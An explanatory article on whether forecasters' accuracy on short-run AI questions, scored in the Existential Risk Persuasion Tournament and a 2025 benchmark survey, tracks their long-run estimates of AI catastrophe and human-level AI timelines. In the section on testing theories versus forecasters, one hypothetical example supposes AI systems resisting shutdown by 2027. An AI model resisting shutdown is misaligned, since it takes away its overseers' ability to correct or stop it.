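# Does accuracy on short-run AI questions predict forecasters' long-run views of AI risk?

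## Why short-run accuracy is used to judge long-run forecasts

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often state their views as probabilities, such as a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 or a 50% chance that machines can do every human job by 2040. Nobody can check the extinction forecast for more than seventy years. Researchers have therefore used questions that settle sooner, such as how well AI systems will do on a mathematics test next year, and asked whether people who answer these well also hold distinctive views about the distant future. Short-run accuracy is how close a person's probabilities came to the outcomes of questions that resolved (had their outcomes settled) within about three years. A long-run AI view is a person's probability of AI-caused catastrophe or extinction by a distant date, or the date by which they expect human-level AI.

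Informed people disagree widely about long-run AI risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which people with strong forecasting records and specialists in particular risks debated the same questions for months. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median AI specialist put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, against 0.38% for the median forecaster with a strong record. The individual estimates that Hadshar gathered from elsewhere range from 0.0005% to 10%, though their definitions and end dates vary.

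Waiting for long-run forecasts to resolve is a poor way to find out who is right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance: the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, while early indicators of a risk resolve quickly but have a debatable connection to it. The extinction question would also reveal little once it resolved. If humanity survives to 2100, the forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 3% will have given survival a 97% chance, and the one who put it at 0.38% will have given it 99.62%. The ratio is 1.03, so survival would shift the odds in favor of the second forecaster by only about 3%. If humanity does not survive, hardly anyone will be left to compare the forecasts.

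### How to score a probability

One surprise doesn't refute a forecast of 70%, so judging forecasters takes a rule that turns many probabilities and outcomes into a number. Most tournaments use the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and has long served to grade weather forecasts:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability a person gave on question $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and $N$ is the number of questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every score and stretches the scale to 2.)

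Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI system will score above 80% on a certain test by the end of the year, and Ben thinks there is a 30% chance. If a system does it, Ana scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and Ben scores $(0.3-1)^2 = 0.49$, where lower is better. If none does, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.09. Either result is only weak evidence of who is the better forecaster, because the person with the better estimate can be unlucky.

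The rule also rewards honesty. Suppose Ana believes the chance is $q$ but reports $p$. By her own lights, her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero only when Ana reports what she believes, so shading her answer in either direction worsens her expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The second term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which she cannot change. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.02 for an event with a 2% chance.

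That second term is why raw scores mislead. Imagine Carl, who answers a different question, one on which nearly everybody else says 2%. Carl says 10%, the event doesn't happen, and he scores 0.01. This looks better than Ana's 0.04, but Carl did worse than almost everyone who faced his question. The problem was a live one for Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, because the forecasters they studied picked their own questions and could flatter their scores by picking easy ones. Their fix was to compare each person with the other people who answered the same question. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, write out the standardized score for forecaster $f$ on question $q$, which in simplified notation is

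$$z_{f,q} = \frac{B_{f,q} - \text{mean}(B_q)}{\text{SD}(B_q)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over everyone who answered. If a system passes the test, and the whole field averaged 0.25 on the question with a standard deviation of 0.15, Ana's standardized score is −1.4 and Ben's is +1.6. Averaging these over many questions gives a measure of relative accuracy, with negative numbers meaning better than the field. It ranks people within a pool and leaves open how good the pool is. If everyone expects AI to improve too slowly, the best of them can still be badly off.

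### Superforecasters

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at predicting world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of volunteers. Each season lasted about nine months and included more than a hundred questions. After each one, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in elite teams for the next season. These people are the superforecasters, and later studies of AI risk, including the XPT, recruited people with this kind of record.

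The questions they had excelled at were mostly geopolitical and short-run. Examples from Mellers and colleagues include whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012, and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt within two months. The average question stayed open for 109 days and the longest for 418.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the second year the superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth. They did not slide back toward the average, although skeptics had expected them to turn out to be lucky. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports somewhat less persistence. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters the correlation between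 one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. The persistence is striking, but it doesn't measure talent alone, because promotion gave superforecasters sharp teammates who shared information, and forecasters in teams did better than those working alone. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well the superforecasters would have done without the label.

Ordinary participants provide cleaner evidence. Mellers and colleagues left the superforecasters out of their main analysis and followed 743 others over 199 questions. After the first 25 questions closed, they picked out the 100 most accurate people and the 100 least accurate. The typical person had attempted about 15 of those 25. Over the remaining questions, the two groups' scores stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart. So skill at this kind of question exists, and it starts to show after fairly few questions.

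Forecasters who had been accurate on geopolitical questions came to be trusted on other subjects because the alternative, trusting credentials, had a poor record. Tetlock's earlier study had gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who often failed to beat simple statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues later argued that tournaments could help with polarized debates generally, because if one camp's forecasts are consistently more accurate, the other camp comes under pressure to reconsider. The debate over AI risk seemed a good candidate because it had rival camps and lacked decisive data. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the XPT's first resolved questions, describes the ideal as using short-term skill to assess how far to trust judgments about humanity's long-term future.

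The same reasoning appears more casually in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The post says that participants in an earlier survey had been about right on AI test scores, and that this "would naively indicate" that their expected date for human-level AI was about right too. "Naively" is fair, because accuracy on test scores isn't enough to support the inference by itself.

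The superforecasters earned their record in a tournament whose organizers, according to Kokotajlo, chose questions to which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. Doing well on such questions is almost no evidence that someone can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% one, and the dispute over AI extinction is about a difference of that size. Hadshar also notes that there is little evidence on whether superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, or to forecasts decades out.

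*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) summarizes an analysis of why training, teamwork and elite teams improved accuracy. More than half of the gain came from reducing noise, meaning random scatter in people's estimates. Steadier judgment should help on almost any topic, which is a reason to consider superforecasters' views on AI. But steady forecasters can still be consistently wrong about a technology they don't understand. The tournament data contain no direct evidence about long-range AI questions, but Kokotajlo is cautiously hopeful because accuracy on one geopolitical topic went with accuracy on quite different ones, which looks more like general good judgment than a set of narrow techniques.

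### Timelines and human-level AI

The other kind of long-run AI view is a belief about when human-level AI will arrive. A person's timeline is the date by which they expect it, usually the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of having arrived. "Human-level AI" is too loose a term for a survey, so many researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers 352 machine-learning researchers, HLMI means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers a later survey, uses the same wording and lists two instructions that go with it. Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and they should "think feasibility, not adoption," because HLMI arrives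 when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

Timelines differ between groups and move quickly within them. In 2023, the pooled answers of 1,714 AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the same survey in 2022. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the 421 respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025, run by the publication AI Digest, expected HLMI by 2030. Many of these respondents worked in AI, and most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, so they were not a random sample.

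Wording may account for some of the spread. Epoch AI reads that survey's definition as including robotics, while the AI Futures Project says the survey asked about AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task. Someone who expects software to advance faster than robotics could consistently give dates a decade apart for the two definitions.

Timelines also differ from risk estimates. One person might expect HLMI in 2032 and think it will go well, while another might expect it in 2070 and think it will probably kill everyone. But some timeline forecasts can be checked soon. By the early 2030s it should be possible to begin to assess forecasters who were confident that HLMI would arrive by 2030, while a forecast of a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 will still be unresolved.

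### Two questions about track records

Discussions of forecasters' records often run together two separate questions:

- **(a)** Do people who are accurate in the short run hold different long-run views from people who are less accurate?
- **(b)** Are people who are accurate in the short run also more accurate in the long run?

Researchers can answer (a) with resolved short-run questions and each participant's long-run probabilities, both of which already exist, but they need the long-run outcomes to answer (b).

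Suppose a study found that the most accurate quarter of forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and the least accurate quarter put it at 5%. The answer to (a) would clearly be yes. Concluding that the real risk is nearer 0.1% also requires believing (b), that whatever made the first group accurate over a few months also helps over decades. It might not, because the accurate forecasters could share a habit of predicting that things will stay roughly as they are. That works for most questions about the next six months but could fail badly on a question about the next eighty years. If the accurate forecasters' estimates instead had the same middle and spread as everyone else's, even a firm yes to (b) would give little direction, since the forecasters who deserved extra weight would disagree among themselves as much as the rest.

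Short-run questions can test either a theory or the person who holds it, a distinction drawn by Tetlock and colleagues. If someone's theory of AI catastrophe implies that AI systems will resist shutdown by 2027, the outcome is evidence about the theory, whoever holds it. A track record is evidence about the forecaster, and therefore about all their other beliefs, including those with no logical connection to the questions they got right.

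For AI catastrophe, existing data bear on (a), but nobody can yet test (b). In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute set out a plan to compare the same people's accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050. That comparison will help test (b) for things like technology costs and research spending, but it won't make it possible to score anyone's probability of extinction by 2100. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in their ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

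Most of the research so far addresses (a). Some researchers have scored the XPT's early questions and compared the results with participants' risk estimates. Others have compared survey respondents who have short timelines with those who have long ones, or followed panels of experts as their forecasts come due. When there are no outcomes to score, researchers can use a person's skill at predicting other forecasters' answers as a proxy for accuracy. The evidence on (b) comes mainly from the few projects outside AI that scored forecasts many years after people made them.

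## The 2022 tournament: accuracy on 38 questions against risk estimates for 2100

In the XPT, the same people forecast events due within three years and the chance of catastrophe by 2100, which allows the comparison that question (a) calls for. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute then scored the participants and found no clear relationship between their accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. How much weight this result deserves depends on the details of the tournament, some of which are unusual.

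### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of the institute's early posts swap the two figures. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and nine in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI catastrophe.

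Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that three superforecasters told him they were declining to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy forecasting them. The most worried experts may have preferred working on the risks to spending 50 hours on a forecasting exercise. If both groups stayed away, the tournament lost some of the people with the strongest views in each direction.

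Every participant had to estimate the chance of catastrophe and of extinction from AI and several other sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more, and some answered all of them. Because the subsets were random, two participants' short-run records could cover quite different questions. Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), counts 59 questions in total. The institute's figure of 172 presumably treats each date as a separate question.

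The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could update once more.

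At every stage participants explained their reasoning as well as giving numbers. Karger puts the total at more than five million words.

The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be awarded once those dates had passed, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Waiting until 2100 to award prizes wasn't practical, so on the longer-run questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, as Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. They also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates had voted their comments and explanations the most useful. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

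These arguments changed few minds. The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doesn't put much weight even on this movement, because participants influenced one another and other things were happening in the world during those months.

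Too few participants answered the short-run questions both early and late for the organizers to measure how much participants persuaded each other on them, so the organizers reported final answers. By then, participants had spent months reading their teammates' reasoning, which may have influenced their short-run forecasts considerably. This influence would tend to shrink the differences in accuracy that the later analysis relied on.

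### What the two groups believed about 2100

In the XPT, an event counted as a catastrophe if it killed a tenth or more of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Karger gave these final estimates to Rodriguez and Harris:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
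| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

"Experts" means specialists in the risk concerned, except for extinction from any cause, where it means all the experts in the tournament.

The groups' agreement about asteroids and other natural causes counts against the simplest explanation of the gap on AI, which is that experts give high estimates for every risk. Scientists can use a long geological record to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The groups agreed when they had that kind of evidence, but not when they had to rely on arguments about a new technology.

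The disagreement affects people who use these figures. When Clancy studied whether faster science is worth its dangers, he treated the XPT forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe. According to Rodriguez, Clancy's results changed a great deal depending on whether he used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'. Karger advises concluding that the answer is uncertain in such cases, but it would be more useful to know which group to believe.

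People may not hold these long-run probabilities firmly. The organizers surveyed several hundred members of the public online, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, between the superforecasters and the experts. When the organizers showed the same people a list of eight or ten rare events with their true probabilities and asked again, the median answer fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up with a different list, several people chose the lowest number they were shown, perhaps to mean "very unlikely". When Karger gave the interview, nobody had tried this on the superforecasters or the experts. They had thought about the question for months, so their answers would probably change less, but it would be surprising if they didn't change at all.

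The participants weren't always consistent either. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median estimate of 15% for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070. The organizers defined this as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. When asked about growth of that size by 2100, without any mention of AI, the same group gave a median of 5%. Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so if every respondent had been consistent, the 2100 median would have been at least as high as the 2070 one. The survey offered no prizes, and people may have hurried through it. Still, a single answer is a noisy measure of what someone believes about the long run, and noise in either that measure or the accuracy scores makes a real relationship between them harder to find.

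### Scoring the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* came out in September 2025. Its 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and other indicators of AI progress.

Questions like these don't all produce the same kind of answer. Whether a country will use a nuclear weapon calls for a probability, and the Brier score can grade it. The price of hydrogen calls for a number. On at least some of the numerical questions, XPT participants gave three figures, which they thought the truth had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. A common way to grade such a figure is the quantile loss. If someone thinks there is a chance $\tau$ that the truth will fall below $x$, and the truth turns out to be $y$, the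 loss is

$$L_\tau(x,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x \\ (1-\tau)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y < x. \end{cases}$$

For a middle estimate, where $\tau$ is 0.5, the loss is half the distance between the estimate and the truth. If a kilogram of hydrogen cost $7.50, someone whose middle estimate was $3.50 would have a loss of 2, and someone who said $4.50 would have a loss of 1.5. For a high estimate, where $\tau$ is 0.95, the loss grows quickly with distance if the truth is above the estimate and slowly if it is below, so people do best by giving a figure they expect the truth to exceed only one time in twenty.

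Losses in dollars per kilogram can't be averaged directly with Brier scores. Standardizing the results for each question puts them on a common scale, so the institute's summary gives differences in accuracy in standard deviations.

Groups of participants differed very little in accuracy. Superforecasters and experts working within their own fields had nearly identical scores. The most accurate group in the tournament outscored the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 57th.

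A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. So scores on the 38 questions could distinguish good forecasts from poor ones, at least when the difference was large. Talent may not explain all of that difference, since the participants had spent months on the subject with other well-informed people.

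Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities that kept moving as before. A person can score well on such questions by assuming that the near future will resemble the recent past, but that assumption may not hold over eighty years. High accuracy on these questions therefore doesn't clearly show that a forecaster's risk estimates for 2100 are reliable.

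Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, because individual errors in opposite directions cancel out. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change method, and they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median is useful for short-run questions such as next year's carbon capture, but less useful for the risk of extinction from AI, where the answer depends on which group's median one takes.

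### Accurate participants and their estimates of risk

To compare accuracy with beliefs, the institute sorted participants into quarters by their short-run scores, with about 42 people in each quarter if everyone received a score. It then took each quarter's median estimate of risk by 2100 and used bootstrapping to put a 95% confidence interval around it. Bootstrapping means repeatedly drawing a new random sample from the group, in which some people appear more than once and others not at all, and finding the median each time. The spread of these medians indicates how much the figure depends on which people happened to take part.

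The medians would fall from the least accurate quarter to the most accurate if accurate forecasters tended to be skeptics about catastrophe, and rise if they tended to be worriers. The Forecasting Research Institute found no consistent relationship between accuracy and views on long-run risk. It also calculated the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no straight-line relationship. All were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence" about whose long-run assessments are most credible.

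The published summary reports accuracy on all 38 questions together, so a person's score includes how well they forecast bioweapons and the price of hydrogen, which may have little to do with how well they understand AI. The summary gives no separate correlation for the AI questions, and none between accuracy and the date by which participants expected advanced AI.

Karger had expected a result like this. A year earlier he told Rodriguez and Harris that he foresaw "a muddy picture", because he and his colleagues had already compared the short-run forecasts of the third of participants who were most worried about AI with those of the third who were least worried. They looked for questions on which the two groups' median forecasts were far apart, and found few. If two people make the same forecasts for 2024, the events of that year can't show which of them is the better forecaster, however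 much they disagree about 2100.

People disagreed a lot about the century but little about the next two years. Karger's explanation is that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start. Suppose some measure of AI's impact is now at 100, and one person expects it to grow by half every year while another expects it to rise by 50 points every year. Both predict 150 after one year. After two years they predict 225 and 200, a difference that noise in the data could easily hide. After twenty years the first person expects more than 330,000 and the second expects 1,100.

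Karger and colleagues give a less charitable account in their 2025 paper on the tournament. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. To them this looks like the behavior of people who search for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely when there is less risk of embarrassing feedback. They may be right, but someone who honestly thinks the danger will come from systems far more capable than those of 2024 would make the same forecasts. The pattern therefore can't show which account is right, and each may be true of some participants.

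### AI moved faster than either group expected

Participants in the XPT stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had forecast how well AI systems would do on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). They had also forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

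These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group did well, but the experts did better on all four items, by a factor of between two and four. The four outcomes share a cause, since language models in general improved faster than people expected, and anyone who had foreseen that would have done well on all of them. As evidence, they are probably much closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the four factors together gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' picture of AI over the superforecasters', but that overstates the evidence because it treats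 the outcomes as independent.

Forecasters also predicted how much developers would spend on the most expensive training run by 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million. Before the question closed, Karger expected both figures to be too low and the superforecasters' to be further off.

The two groups tied overall partly because the experts did worse on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made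 their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

Simple arithmetic accounts for some of the rest. Suppose the experts were half a standard deviation better on the four AI outcomes in the table and the groups were level on the other 34 questions. The experts' overall lead would be $4 \times 0.5 / 38$, or about 0.05 standard deviations, which would be invisible in a tournament of this size. Being worse by only 0.06 on the other 34 would wipe it out. (These are illustrative numbers, and the 38 questions included other indicators of AI progress too.)

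The expert group also changes from one question to the next, because the institute compared superforecasters with experts forecasting within their own domains. The experts who were too hopeful about hydrogen were therefore mostly not the ones who did relatively well on MATH. A climate specialist's mistake about hydrogen is no reason to trust an AI specialist less about AI. For someone deciding whom to consult about next year's AI benchmarks, the AI results, which favor the AI experts, matter more than the tie across all 38 questions.

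The advantage may rest on few people, however. Hadshar reports that 27 to 34 superforecasters answered two of the tournament's longer-run AI questions, but only five to nine AI experts did. Results from groups that small can vary widely. The XPT's AI experts gave a median probability of 25% to a year of 15% economic growth by 2100, while the superforecasters gave about 3%. Karger cites this as one of the strongest disagreements between the two groups, but Hadshar's account shows that the 25% came from five people. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey after the tournament, their median was 5%.

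The experts were both more accurate about AI and more worried about it, but they differed from the other group in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence that accuracy about AI goes with worry. People who follow AI closely probably had better information about benchmarks in 2022, and people who were already worried about AI are more likely to have gone to work on it. Together, these would produce the same pattern even if learning more about benchmarks had no effect on anyone's estimate of extinction risk. A better test is to compare forecasters within a group. Karger's impression was that experts who expected more spending on training runs didn't differ much about risk from those who expected less.

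The near-zero correlations still don't rule out a relationship confined to AI. A participant who expected every technology to advance quickly, and therefore thought AI catastrophe fairly likely, would do well on MATH and badly on hydrogen. If many participants were like this, accuracy on AI questions would go with higher estimates of AI risk and accuracy on climate questions with lower ones, and the correlation for all 38 questions could be zero. Karger's comparison of the most and least worried thirds makes this less likely, since the two groups had few short-run differences of any kind. A correlation calculated on the AI questions alone would be more direct evidence, though the small number of AI experts would limit what it could show.

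### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after forecasters answered them. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to check whether forecasters who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over a longer period, which would partly test question (b). It also plans to check whether those who forecast well over five to eight years hold distinctive views about existential risk.

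Some of the AI questions will distinguish between the two groups' views better than others. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. A yes would shift the odds ninefold toward the experts' view, but a no would shift them only about 9% toward the superforecasters' view, because both groups thought a yes unlikely. The result also depends on Bostrom's judgment alone, and the experts' 9% is the median of only five forecasts.

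A question with more detailed criteria asks when a single AI system will be able to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which a hostile questioner tries to tell it from a human;
- answer questions well across diverse fields;
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. Such a system appearing by the end of 2030 would be earlier than the superforecasters' range and just inside the experts'. But the participants wouldn't count it as human-level AI. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labor or transform the world to a comparable degree.

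Other questions concern the economy, which is closer to what the two groups were arguing about. They cover US spending on computer research and development, the share of people in the labor force in rich countries, and the share of US output from software and information services. In the tournament, people who disagreed about AI risk often agreed about what AI systems would be able to do but disagreed about what would follow. Karger thinks the pace at which AI's abilities turn into economic growth is a key reason their risk estimates differ. Benchmark scores can't reveal much about that pace, but employment and output might begin to by 2030.

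The rest of the 2030 questions deal with global temperature, green technology, disease and nuclear weapons. On disease, superforecasters and experts both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, so the outcome won't favor either group. It can still help separate accurate individuals from inaccurate ones.

The institute already has the forecasts from 2022, so it can score them all, including those from people who would not take part again. But the estimates of long-run risk also date from 2022. Someone who gave AI extinction a 0.1% chance that October may have changed their mind within weeks, when ChatGPT appeared. If so, a comparison in 2030 would link their accuracy to a view they no longer hold.

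## Surveys that compared the accuracy of people with short and long timelines

AI Digest surveyed 421 people on AI progress in 2025 and also asked for their timelines. After the year ended, Epoch AI compared the scores of people with earlier and later timelines and found that the two groups scored almost the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison was broader, because the XPT's accuracy scores cover many topics besides AI, and it used risk estimates instead of timelines.

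### The survey and its respondents

The survey opened on November 30, 2024, when people were arguing about whether AI progress was about to stall, and closed on January 20, 2025. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the organizers promoted it online and among people they knew. Several well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have brought in some of their followers.

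Recruiting this way produced an unusual group. Epoch AI reports that 73% of respondents claimed professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years of it or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance that its effects would be extremely bad for humanity above 10%. (The survey's own wording was "every cognitive task", so their dates didn't have to allow for capable robots.)

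Five of the questions asked respondents to predict the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025. The organizers chose benchmarks related to AI research and development because many people with short timelines expect AI to speed up its own improvement.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
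| SWE-bench Verified (bugs and requests from real software projects) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which scores changed so much. The median was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, as was the AI 2027 scenario, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The largest error was on Cybench, perhaps partly because the organizers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Adding the same 27-point gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

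Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and between 127 and 149 did so for each benchmark. On average, 81% of these ranges contained the result, so the people who gave them judged their uncertainty about benchmarks very well. They may have been more careful than the other respondents.

### Scores by timeline

Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, chose the scoring method and decided how each question resolved, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard, as he explains in the project's post. Epoch AI's article doesn't give the scoring formula. Higher scores are better. Scores on the leaderboard run from about −6 to 2, and the averages are close to zero, so zero is roughly a typical result.

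On the five benchmarks, the two groups scored as follows:

| Expected date of HLMI | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

People with later timelines did slightly better, by 0.073 on average. Epoch AI ran a t-test on the difference and got a p-value of 0.39, which means that if the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would still appear 39% of the time.

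The p-value also makes it possible to work out roughly how large the real gap could be. With samples this big, a p-value of 0.39 corresponds to a gap of about 0.86 standard errors, where the standard error (SE) measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of respondents to another. Therefore

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{0.073}{0.86} \approx 0.085$$

and the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.073 \pm 1.96 \times 0.085 \approx -0.09 \text{ to } +0.24.$$

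The data are compatible with a small accuracy advantage for people with short timelines, no difference, or a somewhat larger advantage for people with long timelines.

The top of that interval, 0.24, is better compared with the typical spread between people's scores than with the leaderboard's eight-point range, which a few very bad scores can widen a lot. Between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question. If nearly all of them gave a timeline and they split about evenly, a standard error of 0.085 implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8. The observed gap is then about 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to +0.3.

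If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group with longer timelines has about a 52% chance of scoring better than a randomly chosen person from the other group, with an interval of 47% to 58%. A large difference in skill between the groups would have shown up, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed. A modest difference wouldn't help much in deciding whose timeline to believe, though. The result fits with the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that accuracy in the XPT had no clear relationship with beliefs about existential risk.

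### Why the groups tied

People who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the other group, on FrontierMath for example. The two groups could still be equally accurate because the results often fell between their forecasts. For instance, forecasts of 45% and 36% on FrontierMath would miss a result of 40.7% by 4.3 and 4.7 percentage points.

The tie therefore depended partly on how fast AI progressed in 2025. If AI had progressed much faster, people with higher forecasts would have scored better on most of the benchmarks, and slower progress would have favored people with lower forecasts. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated, so the five benchmarks, like the AI outcomes in the XPT, are not fully independent tests.

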